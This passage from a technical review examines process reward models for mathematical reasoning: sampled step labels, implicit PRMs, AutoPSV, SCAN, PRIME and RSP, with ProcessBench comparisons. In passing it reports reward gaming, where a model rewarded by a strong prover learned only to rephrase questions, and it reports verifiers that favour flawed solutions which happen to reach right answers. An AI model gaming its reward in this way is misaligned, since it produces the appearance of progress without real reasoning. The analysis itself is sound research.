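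The annotation method can raise the measured rates, because a missing justification can count as an error. A lucky guess on an olympiad problem may be labelled faulty even if it contains no false statement, and a stricter or looser standard of proof would change the rates. The method can also lower them, because solutions were discarded when too few annotators agreed on the exact step that was wrong, even if all of them saw a flaw. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the solutions that ended up labelled sound, but on only 48% of those labelled faulty. Faulty solutions were probably discarded more often, so the true rates may be higher.

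The 3.5% on GSM8K is also lower than the 11.4% in the earlier study, but the models were newer and the standard of agreement was different. The earlier figure drops to 4.8% if both of the 2022 raters have to find fault. The solutions in ProcessBench come from open models from 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and the rates for today's much stronger models may differ at every level of difficulty.

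Later work describes how such solutions come about. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and writes the correct answer, x = 73, in the next line. The paper calls this a miracle step and distinguishes it from numerical coincidence, where an invalid method happens to produce the right number, and from solutions that find some of the answers without showing that there are no others. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) presents olympiad cases and lists circular reasoning, in which a solution assumes what it should prove, among the flaws to look for.

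These studies use different criteria for flawed reasoning, which makes any rates they give hard to compare. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) counts random guessing and skipped steps as flaws. *Curing Miracle Steps* excuses an error that the model corrects itself, while the labelling rules in some of the earlier papers would count it against the step. *FAPO* (2025) calls right answers reached by wrong steps "flawed positives". It gives its checker the reference answer, which a verifier judging new problems would not have.

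### What this does to outcome labels on harder problems

Miracle steps are especially damaging for a learner that has only outcome labels. The 73 cannot have come from the wrong equation, so the model must have reached it some other way. If the model would have written 73 after any equation, the wrong one had no more effect on the answer than the nonsense in the face-mask solution, and outcome labels cannot reveal the error.

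Guessing can also cause a verifier to score an invalid step above a valid one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem asks for the hundredth term of a sequence. Half of a model's solutions work out the first four terms and assume that the pattern continues, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. The other half start a proper derivation, but the algebra is long and only 60% finish it correctly. A verifier that learns these success rates correctly will score the unjustified assumption above the first valid line of the derivation, and more data of this kind will only reinforce that ranking. Here the invalid step fails less often than the valid one, unlike in the earlier calculation, where 30% of errors were harmless but invalid steps still failed more often.

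Harder problems therefore make both kinds of outcome label less informative. Wrong answers are so common that each one adds little, and right answers are scarcer and more often come from flawed solutions. On GSM8K, 3.5% of right answers come from flawed solutions, so a verifier can fit most of the "correct" labels by accepting only sound solutions. When the share is 51.8%, most solutions labelled "correct" are flawed, and the verifier may fit the labels best by accepting the flaws.

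In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, relabelling the flawed solutions improved the ORM, but the judge that relabelled them had been trained on about 800,000 human step labels. An outcome-trained verifier might be able to relabel solutions instead, and the fall in trace error to 5.5% suggests that this can work on grade-school problems. None of these studies tested it where half of the solutions with right answers are flawed.

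## Step labels estimated by completing partial solutions many times

The same partial solution rarely occurs twice in a fixed set of solutions, so researchers cut each solution after every step and have a model finish it from there several times. They label the last step before each cut with the share of completions that reach the right answer. Estimates made by repeated random sampling are called Monte Carlo estimates.

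Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used the method to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems without human annotators. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and they give two ways of turning that into a label. If K of N completions succeed, then

hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

soft label = K / N.

They call the model that writes the completions the completer. They used eight completions per step and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

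### What the completions add

This method needs a model that can continue a solution from any point. It also needs a reference answer to each problem, so that a program can mark the new completions. A set of marked solutions is therefore not enough. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, point out that the need for a reference answer rules out open-ended tasks. The method also takes a lot of compute, since eight completions for each step of a ten-step solution make 80 in total.

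If the model that wrote the solutions also completes the partial ones, its completions provide no information that unlimited outcome labels would not. Sampling completions only produces many solutions with the same opening sooner.

Using a different model to complete the partial solutions can add new information. The model described earlier writes "Let us simplify the equation" before every faulty division. All its own completions from that phrase fail, so the harmless phrase is labelled as the error. A model without this habit would often succeed from the phrase and usually fail from the division, so its completions would locate the error at the division. Outcome labels on the first model's solutions don't contain this information, which comes from the second model's behaviour.

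### What eight completions can get wrong

If each completion of a partial solution succeeds with probability q, the soft label has expected value q. The hard label has expected value 1 − (1 − q)^N, the probability that at least one of N completions succeeds. A verifier trained on either label therefore learns to predict future success, and a step's validity affects either label only by changing q.

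If a step is invalid but the completer repairs the mistake in five of eight completions, the hard rule marks the step correct and the soft label is 0.625. If a step in a difficult problem is valid but the completer succeeds from it with probability only 0.2, all eight completions fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, and the hard rule then marks the step incorrect.

More completions make the hard rule's label more accurate for the valid step but less accurate for invalid ones. The table gives the chance that the rule marks a step correct.

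| Step | 4 completions | 8 completions | 64 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, success probability 0.2 | 59% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| Invalid, repaired 5% of the time | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| Invalid, repaired 62.5% of the time | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

*Math-Shepherd* compares its estimated labels with hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. With four completions per step, the hard labels matched the hand labels on 86% of steps. The match got worse with more completions, which the paper attributes to invalid steps being labelled correct. The 86% is close to the 85% that Uesato and colleagues reported, on different steps, for an ORM trained without any extra completions. It also comes from grade-school problems, where a step's validity and the success of its completions are most closely linked.

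Requiring more than one success before calling a step correct catches some repaired errors but rejects more valid steps. With a minimum of two successes in eight, the valid step in the table passes only 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried every cut-off from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that verifiers got worse as the cut-off rose, so they recommend accepting a step after a single success.

Labels that rest on one or two successes are still the least reliable. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of the hard rule, but it counts a step as reliable if its success probability is high enough, so it too measures noise against future success. Li and colleagues object that training on K/N treats a noisy count as the probability itself. They model the count instead, which can improve the estimate of q but still makes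 q the target.

### Searching for the first error

Luo and colleagues use fewer completions by looking only for the first error, using binary search. They take a solution with a wrong answer and complete it from the middle. If any completion reaches the right answer, they treat the first half as correct and search the second half. If none does, they search the first half. In their illustration, completions succeed after steps 4 and 6 but not after step 7, so three rounds place the first error in step 7. For an eight-step solution, that takes 24 completions instead of 64.

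The search assumes that success is possible after every valid step and impossible after an error. If step 4 is valid but each completion from it succeeds with probability 0.2, there is a 17% chance that all of them fail. The search then moves to the wrong half and never returns to the steps that contain the error.

Luo and colleagues also reuse completions that fail after a promising start, treating each as another solution to search. With the same computing budget, they collected 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from completing the solution from every step in turn. However, many of the 15 million come from solutions that share their opening steps, so they are less varied than the same number of labels from separate solutions would be.

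### Sampled, model-judged and human labels

Zhang and colleagues compared sampled labels with labels from a language model acting as a judge and with the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. They trained every verifier from the same seven-billion-parameter model. The last two columns give F1 on the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part |
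|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Sampling (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model as judge (new data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The two middle rows use the same solutions, so they give the cleanest comparison. Sampled labels did better than the judge's labels on grade-school problems and much worse on olympiad ones. On Omni-MATH, the verifier with sampled labels accepted only 54% of fault-free solutions, while the one with the judge's labels accepted 95%. One would expect this if the completer often fails after valid steps in hard problems. By contrast, the verifier trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95% of fault-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the errors.

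In the last three rows, ranking by best-of-8 accuracy gives the reverse of the order by ProcessBench F1. The best-of-8 ranking is weak evidence by itself, because the accuracies differ by only a point and majority voting beat all three with 66.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, since a verifier that rejects them can lose points on best-of-8. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the verifier trained on *Math-Shepherd* data identified the error in 3.8% of cases, averaged over the benchmark's four parts, while the one trained on human labels identified it in 38.2%. Sampling is badly suited to these cases, because a model that has once reached the right answer after an invalid step can often do so again.

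The best way to combine step scores also depends on the labels. For verifiers trained on sampled labels, choosing solutions by the last step's score worked better than using the product or minimum of all the scores. For verifiers trained on human or judge labels, it worked worse. If each score is a probability of eventual success, the last score already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times. A solution with an even chance of success after each of three steps would get 0.125, although its chance is still one half.

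### Cleaning the labels

Zhang and colleagues then combined sampling with the judge, keeping a solution only if both methods agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A verifier trained on this remainder did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000 solutions. Another verifier of the same size, trained on 1.5 million solutions filtered from three million, scored 73.5. The judge, a model about ten times larger, scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors itself. Agreement between the two unreliable methods seems to have been more useful than either method alone, but the combined method also depends on the judge's ability to check steps, so it no longer uses outcome labels alone.

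The filtering also affects whether hard or soft labels work better. In Zhang and colleagues' early trials, both gave an F1 of 40.2, but hard labels were clearly better once the doubtful solutions were removed. The researchers argue that a step is either valid or not, so giving a valid step a soft label below 1 only blurs the distinction. Luo and colleagues found the reverse on their own small test set, where a verifier trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

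*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* addresses errors that completions repair. A language model reads each successful completion and checks whether it explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the example with five repairs in eight, this would change the label from "correct" to "incorrect". The check would not catch the nonsense about face masks if the completions ignore that sentence and still reach the right answer. This method, too, relies on a second model's judgement.

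In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to clean the labels without a judge. They first measured the label errors by sampling eight completions from every step in ProcessBench and comparing the first step from which none succeeded with the first mistake marked by humans. Sampling tended to place the mistake too early on problems the completer rarely solved. With more capable completers, it often placed the mistake too late on problems they usually solved, because they could still recover for a while after the mistake.

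Their remedy is to work mainly with problems that the completer can solve and to adjust for difficulty. Near the first step with no successes, they replace the hard label with

min(q̂_t / q̂_0, 1),

where q̂_t is the share of completions that succeed after step t and q̂_0 is the share of attempts that succeed from the bare problem. A success rate of 0.2 gives a label of 1 if the completer solves the problem 20% of the time from scratch, but only 0.25 if it solves it 80% of the time. The adjustment helps valid steps in hard problems more than it helps with repairs. An invalid step with five successes in eight still gets 0.78 when the completer's usual rate is 80%.

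With 197,000 solutions, SCAN reached an average F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for the same base model trained on human labels. Its lead came from the easier parts, GSM8K and MATH, where it was ahead by 12.7 and 2.7 points. It was level on Omni-MATH and 4.8 points behind on OlympiadBench, where it accepted 48% of the fault-free solutions and the verifier trained on human labels accepted 87%.

Fan and colleagues put several of these verifiers side by side and added a version of SCAN on a newer base model.

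| Verifier | Labels | Average ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Sampled | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Math-Shepherd* data | Sampled | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human-labelled data | Human | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SCAN | Sampled and denoised | 61.7 |

Base models and training data differ between the first and last rows, so the gap in their scores does not measure the value of denoising. The newer base model scored 63.8 without any such training when Fan and colleagues asked it to write out a check of each step. SCAN gives its scores without writing anything, which is a harder way to use the same knowledge, but its 61.7 does not prove that the model learned to judge steps from sampled labels.

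### When success probability is the better target

The gap between a step's success and its validity may not be a defect if the aim is to get more right answers. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, reinforcement learning with step rewards raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewards from an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, so rewarding only correct steps could hold it back. They propose rewarding each step's advantage, which they call progress and define as how much the step changes the probability of success.

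Progress and success probability can favor different steps when a program searches for a solution by extending several partial solutions and keeping the most promising. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.50, and another, in a different partial solution, raises it from 0.25 to 0.45. A search that uses only success probability keeps the first partial solution, even though its latest step made success less likely. Giving some weight to progress can keep the second, so the search retains more approaches early on, when it is unclear which will work.

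Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress by how much it changes the chance of success of another model, the prover, instead of the model being trained. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm already uses changes in the trained model's own chance of success, so adding them as a reward has no effect. The prover can't be very weak or very strong, because it would then fail or succeed from every partial solution, and its success rate wouldn't show which steps helped.

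They often use as prover the original model with K attempts, of which the best counts. Its success probability is 1 − (1 − q)^K, the same expression as for hard labels. For a step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, the measured progress is:

| Attempts K | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

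In the search experiments with a two-billion-parameter model, four attempts worked better than two or 32. The prover doesn't have to be stronger than the model it helps. A 27-billion-parameter model gained more from a nine-billion-parameter prover than from acting as its own prover.

Search guided by both progress and success probability was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model (ORM) to pick among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, the combined reward beat outcome rewards by more than 6% and reached the same accuracy with about a fifth to a sixth of the data. When the researchers instead rewarded a strong prover's success probability, the model learned only to rephrase the question, since a strong prover can still solve a restated problem.

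These experiments measure whether final answers are correct, so they don't show whether progress scores find invalid steps. A high score for the crossing-out in the fraction example is useful for a search that only has to find the answer, but wrong for a teacher checking the work.

The same approach extends to tasks where a valid step is hard to define. *TreePS-RAG* (2026) trains models that answer questions by searching documents. It grows a tree of possible continuations and estimates each step's value as the share of its descendants that end in the right answer. Each step's reward depends on how its value compares with the average for the question and with the value of the preceding step.

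Sampling errors also affect search. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that overly pessimistic estimates can make a search abandon partial solutions that would have led to the right answer. This can happen when all eight completions of a valid step fail.

Judging whether steps are valid can also help when only the final answer counts. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to estimate both the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of success. It learned to estimate correctness from another model's judgements. On a test of error detection, a verifier of correctness alone did better on early steps, while a predictor of success did better on late ones. This fits the account above, because a solution has more steps left in which to recover from an early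 mistake. Using both estimates to choose among 512 solutions gave the right answer on 63.4% of MATH problems, compared with 58.4% for correctness alone.

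## Step scores extracted from verifiers trained on whole solutions

Completing every partial solution several times takes far more computing than checking each final answer once. It takes less computing to train a verifier on a fixed set of solutions with outcome labels, then read a score from it after every step. Uesato and colleagues' ORM already worked this way, and later methods differ mainly in how they turn the verifier's output into a step score.

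### Copying the outcome label to every step

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved what such scores measure. Their outcome-supervised value model (OVM) learns from prefixes, and every prefix carries the outcome label of the solution it came from. Training minimises the squared difference between score and label. Suppose a prefix occurs in n solutions, of which k reach the right answer. If the verifier gives this prefix the score v, its loss there is

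k(1 − v)² + (n − k)v².

The derivative is zero at v = k/n, the share of these solutions that succeed. As n grows, this share approaches the success probability q_t.

The proof assumes that the verifier can assign a separate score to each prefix. Long prefixes rarely recur in a real data set, so a useful estimate depends on how the network generalises from similar prefixes.

Yu and colleagues argue that a search should follow the partial solutions most likely to succeed, whether or not a grader would call each step correct, so they don't present the score as a judgement of validity. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 1, 1 and 8, the step 1 × 1 = 1 is valid but leaves 1, 1 and 8, which can't make 24. The step 1 + 1 = 2 still allows a solution, (2 + 1) × 8. A judge of validity would accept both steps, while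 an OVM should score the first near zero. A seven-billion-parameter model solved 11% of the puzzles unaided and 78.7% when an OVM guided its search through 20 candidates per step.

### Looking for sudden drops

If the score estimates the chance of success, a mistake should usually make it fall. Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, turn this into a labelling rule. They train a verifier in the same way as an OVM and compute the relative change at each step,

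Δ_t = (f_t − f_(t−1)) / f_(t−1),

where f_t is the score after step t. The first step that cuts the score by half or more counts as the first error. That step and all later ones get the label "incorrect", and the verifier then trains further on these labels.

A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as an error, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 does not. Because the rule depends on changes in the score, it can accept a valid step in a hard problem even when the score is low. However, it also flags valid steps that spoil the chances of success, such as 1 × 1 = 1, and misses errors that don't lower the score.

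The rule misses such an error in the paper's own example. Randy is 12 and wants to complete 10,000 hours of piano practice before he is 20, practising Monday to Friday with two weeks off a year. The task is to find how many hours a day he needs to practise. A model divided 10,000 by 20 to get 500 hours a year, although Randy has only eight years. It then wrote that 500 × 52 = 260, divided 260 by 52, and answered 5, which happens to be right. The verifier's score rose by 20% at the division by 20 and fell by 60% at the false multiplication, so the rule finds the miscalculation but accepts the invalid step before it.

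Lu and colleagues tested the rule only on this kind of miscalculation. A program extracted the equations from a model's solutions to grade-school problems and checked whether the two sides of each were equal. At the chosen threshold, the rule had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.85, although the paper's description of precision does not match the usual definition. Miscalculations usually make the final answer wrong in grade-school problems, so a predictor of success should detect them. The division by 20 would pass the program's check, because 10,000/20 is 500.

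Labelling a GSM8K solution this way required processing 127 tokens on average, compared with 2,808 when labelling with sampled completions. But the new labels come from the verifier's own scores, so they add no information about the solutions it has already seen, and the gains were accordingly small. When the verifier picked one of five GSM8K solutions, further training on the new labels raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the model that wrote the candidates. A fresh verifier trained only on the new labels did slightly worse than the original. Adding 7,000 problems without reference answers, which the verifier could label by itself, raised accuracy by another 1.6 to 2.1 points.

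### A step score from two language models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain step scores without any labelling rule. They call their verifier an implicit PRM. (The name has since spread: *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) applies it to many methods that infer step rewards without step labels.)

A language model assigns a probability to any text. Let π_ref be a frozen reference model and π a copy that training will change. The reward for a whole solution y is

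r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where β is a positive constant, 0.05 in the experiments. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely. One version of training converts r(y) into a predicted probability that the answer is right and compares it with the outcome label by cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Another uses direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of right and wrong solutions.

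The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so r(y) splits into one term per step:

r_t = β log( π(s_t | x, s_1, …, s_(t−1)) / π_ref(s_t | x, s_1, …, s_(t−1)) ).

This term is the step's score. Let v_t = r_1 + … + r_t be the running sum. Yuan and colleagues prove that

v_t = β log E[ e^(r(y)/β) | x, s_1, …, s_t ],

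where the expectation E is over the ways the reference model could continue from step t.

To see why, note that e^(r(y)/β) is just π(y)/π_ref(y). This equals the ratio for the prefix multiplied by the ratio for the continuation c. The prefix is fixed, so only the second ratio varies, and its average over the reference model's continuations is

Σ π_ref(c) × π(c)/π_ref(c) = Σ π(c) = 1.

That leaves the ratio for the prefix, and v_t is β times its logarithm. For example, if the reference model assigns two continuations probability 0.5 each and π assigns them 0.8 and 0.2, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which average 1.

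The proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1, and no outcome labels, so the identity holds for any π. An untrained copy of the reference model satisfies it with a score of zero for every step. A model trained to write its solutions in rhyme would satisfy it too, and would give high scores to steps that rhyme. The expectation is of the verifier's reward r(y), which may have little to do with whether y is right. The identity therefore defines a step score that is consistent with the verifier's score for whole solutions, but it doesn't show that either score tracks validity or even success.

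In reinforcement learning theory, many different step rewards can have the same total. Here, once the rewards of all whole solutions are fixed, the probabilities allow only one way to divide them among the steps. But that division depends on how the reference model would continue, rather than on which step is wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses similar algebra to rewrite a preference between two whole runs of a multi-turn agent as a comparison of their summed step rewards.

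Yuan and colleagues also prove that v_t lies between the average and the maximum of r(y) over the continuations. They liken the average to the soft labels from sampled completions, which they consider too low, and the maximum to the hard labels, which they consider too high. They suggest that a score in between could be more accurate, but that doesn't follow, because a number between two wrong estimates can be further from the truth than one of them. Both bounds are also defined by the verifier's own reward.

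### What perfect training would produce

Outcome labels enter only through training, so it helps to work out what perfect training would give. Suppose the reference model writes unlimited solutions to a problem, and π minimises the cross-entropy loss on them. The best π never writes a wrong solution, and it writes the right ones in the same proportions as the reference model does. If the reference model succeeds with probability q_0, each right solution becomes 1/q_0 times as likely. Then e^(r(y)/β) is 1/q_0 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, and the identity becomes

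v_t = β log( q_t / q_0 ).

A step's score is β log(q_t / q_(t−1)), which is AutoPSV's relative change on a logarithmic scale. So even a perfect implicit PRM recovers changes in success probability. The next table applies both scores to the 64-litre tank example, with an invented success probability of 0.4 before the first step.

| Step | Valid? | Success probability after it | Relative change | Ideal implicit score (β = 0.05) |
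|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tank is 16/64 full. | Yes | 0.3 | −25% | −0.014 |
| 2. Cross out the 6 above and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4. | No | 0.95 | +217% | +0.058 |
| 3. The tank is 1/4 full. | Rests on step 2 | 1 | +5% | +0.003 |

Both methods give their highest score to the invalid step and their lowest to step 1.

A perfect π would solve every problem that the reference model ever solves, but real training falls far short of this ideal. When Yuan and colleagues used their trained verifiers to solve a set of MATH problems, the one trained with cross-entropy solved 28.6% and the one trained with DPO 25.8%, compared with 45.2% for the original model. Training may have shifted probability towards text unlike any labelled solution, which the labels don't constrain. Whatever the cause, one can't assume that the scores are success probabilities.

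### Gains in choosing and training

The original evidence comes from best-of-N selection. Yuan and colleagues trained verifiers on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. They then used the verifiers to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions that three models generated for MATH problems, ranking each solution by its lowest step score.

| Verifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM trained with DPO | 50.4 |
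| Implicit PRM trained with cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| PRM trained on sampled step labels (*Math-Shepherd* method) | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV | 45.7 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.8 |

The cross-entropy version matched the sampled labels with about 1/39 of the compute. The untrained model in the last row scored each step by the probability it assigned to that step, and it did as well as AutoPSV. Much of the ability to choose solutions was therefore present before any training on outcomes. Dropping the reference model when scoring also made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because without π_ref the identity describes an average over random strings of text instead of plausible continuations.

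Yuan and colleagues gave the DPO version a second round of training on step labels, and its average over the nine test settings fell from 50.4 to 50.1. This is weak evidence against step labels, because these came from sampled completions and so also measured future success, and best-of-N wouldn't reward a verifier for learning validity. The researchers caution against concluding that step labels are useless, since theirs were noisy and another training method might have used them better.

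*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, starts with two copies of one model, a solver and an implicit PRM. In each round, the solver writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. The PRM trains on these outcome labels, then scores every token, and the solver learns from both the token scores and the outcomes. Cui and colleagues point out that an incorrect step can still help by ruling out a dead end, so they don't aim to reward correct steps as such.

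After 240 rounds, the solver averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on outcomes alone. It needed 40% as many rounds to reach the same training reward, although each round took 28% longer. The PRM began as a copy of the reference model, so it initially gave every token a score of zero, but it led to better results than a PRM that had already trained on 500,000 other solutions. The previously trained PRM became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the solver changed, unless it kept training too.

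A further experiment suggests that the benefit may not come from locating good steps. Cui and colleagues compared two training signals for token t, with v now summed over tokens:

outcome − v_(t−1)

outcome + (the implicit rewards of token t and all later tokens).

The second signal worked much better, and the paper concludes that implicit PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. But the rewards from token t onwards add up to r(y) − v_(t−1), so the second signal is the first plus r(y), which is the same for every token in the solution. The improvement therefore came from the verifier's score for the whole solution, not from a difference in how the two signals treat individual tokens.

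### When the task is to find the error

None of these experiments tested whether the verifier could locate a mistake. Fan and colleagues tested this in 2026, after re-implementing AutoPSV and the implicit PRM on the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. For comparison, the table includes SCAN, which learns from denoised sampled labels, and the base model without further training, used as a judge that writes out its checks. The last column gives the average accuracy in choosing among eight solutions. Majority voting scored 67.8 on the same task.

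| Verifier | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPSV | 3,200 | 28.6 | 39.0 | 21.5 | 65.9 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 | 45.3 | 63.6 | 34.8 | 67.4 |
| Implicit PRM | 3,200 | 26.7 | 52.6 | 14.4 | 66.5 |
| Implicit PRM | 197,000 | 41.5 | 56.8 | 34.0 | 68.8 |
| SCAN | 197,000 | 61.7 | 81.3 | 45.0 | 69.2 |
| Untrained judge | none | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.1 | 71.6 |

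With about 60 times as many solutions, both outcome-trained methods gained 15 to 17 points in F1 but remained far below the untrained judge. When Fan and colleagues asked the same untrained model for labels without a written check, it scored 47.5, slightly more than either trained verifier. The extracted scores evidently don't capture all of the model's ability to find errors. EurusPRM, an implicit PRM from the PRIME project, did no better, with an F1 of 34.5 after training on outcome labels alone.

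The implicit PRM trailed SCAN by only 0.4 points in best-of-8 selection but by 20 points in finding errors. The invented scores below show how a verifier can choose solutions well and still locate errors badly.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, no errors | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Easy problem, first error in step 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
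| Hard problem, no errors | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The verifier correctly ranks the first solution above the second, by either last score or lowest score. But no single cut-off identifies the errors. A cut-off of 0.7 catches the error in step 3 but also rejects the opening of the hard solution. A cut-off of 0.25 accepts the hard solution but places the error in step 5. AutoPSV's rule also picks step 5, the first step at which the score falls by half. The scores could all be accurate probabilities of success if a mistake in step 3 is often repairable at first but becomes harder to repair later.

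*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* found an even sharper reversal when it compared an OVM with a PRM trained on human step labels, both built on Qwen3-4B. The OVM averaged 73.9% in best-of-N, against 69.1% for the PRM. It was also much better at guiding a step-by-step search on MATH problems, scoring 75.2% against 59.8% when the search tried eight continuations of each partial solution. On ProcessBench, however, the OVM scored 37.6 and the PRM 56.6. The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so the labels may not explain all of this, but we would expect this pattern if the OVM estimates how likely a solution is to succeed and the PRM measures whether its steps are valid.

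### Modelling errors and repairs

The same 2026 paper proposes a verifier that learns from both kinds of label. Its method, Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), treats a partial solution as being in one of two states: valid, or containing an error that nothing has yet fixed. For each step the network predicts a break probability α_t, the chance that the step makes a valid state invalid, and a repair probability ρ_t, the chance that it makes an invalid state valid again. If p_t is the probability that the state is valid after step t, then

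p_t = p_(t−1)(1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1))ρ_t, with p_0 = 1.

If repairs are impossible, p_T is the product of all the terms 1 − α_t, a probabilistic version of the product rule. Allowing repairs relaxes this rule, because p_t can then rise after a likely error. For example, if p_2 = 0.1, α_3 = 0.1 and ρ_3 = 0.6, then p_3 = 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63, so by the verifier's estimate the solution is more likely than not back on track.

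Step labels train p_t at the steps people have marked, and outcome labels train p_T, the final state. Since p_T depends on every earlier break and repair, an outcome label can in principle correct the predictions for any step. The experiments used a fifth of the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, and each training batch contained three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. The table gives the results for three versions of RSP, and its search column averages results over two sets of mathematics problems.

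| Labels | Best-of-N | Search | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |

Adding outcome labels to the step labels raised F1 by 7.5 points, so outcomes can help a verifier find errors once it has learned from some step labels what an error is. Some of this gain doesn't require the break-and-repair model, since adding the outcome label as a target for an ordinary PRM's last score raised that PRM's F1 from 56.6 to 61.5.

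Surprisingly, the version trained on outcome labels alone scored 18.6 points higher than the OVM and about the same as the PRM with human labels. One likely reason is that an OVM must lower its scores for valid steps in failed solutions, while RSP applies the outcome label only to the final state. Still, keeping p_t at 1 until the last step would fit the outcome labels equally well, so RSP's success is probably due in part to the base model's earlier training. A 72-billion-parameter reward model also helped, because the data set's creators had used it to filter the solutions. According to the RSP paper, this filtering reduces the number of right answers reached by wrong steps.

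Outcome labels also only weakly constrain the early step scores of a trained RSP verifier. A change in p_(t−1) changes p_t by a factor of 1 − α_t − ρ_t, and the median of this factor was only 0.092. After two typical steps, less than 1% of the change remains, so the verifier scores most prefixes almost independently of its earlier scores. The link between steps still mattered during training, since F1 fell from 65.8 to 61.8 when the outcome loss was kept from adjusting earlier steps.

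The repair probabilities are harder to assess. Neither the human labels nor ProcessBench goes past the first error, so there are almost no repairs to learn from or to test on. Removing repairs from the model lowered F1 by 1.3 points and search performance by 3.3 points. Steps that another language model judged to be repaired generally got higher repair scores than those it judged unrepaired.

When the number of outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one increased from one to nine, search accuracy rose from about 69% to over 72%, and reinforcement learning guided by the verifier also improved. The ProcessBench score stayed roughly the same.

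## Verifiers that write out their checks and are rewarded for the verdict

AutoPSV and implicit PRMs found errors less reliably than an untrained model that wrote out its checks before marking the steps. Fan and colleagues therefore train a model to write these checks. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), has a language model reason about a solution, mark each step and label the final answer right or wrong. The reward depends only on the final-answer label.

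### How a verdict can train step marks

The model receives a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs, which serve as the steps. A prompt tells it to think through the solution, find where the reasoning first becomes invalid, and then give each step and the final answer a 1 or a 0. A step should get a 0 if it is incorrect, unsupported or dependent on an earlier incorrect step.

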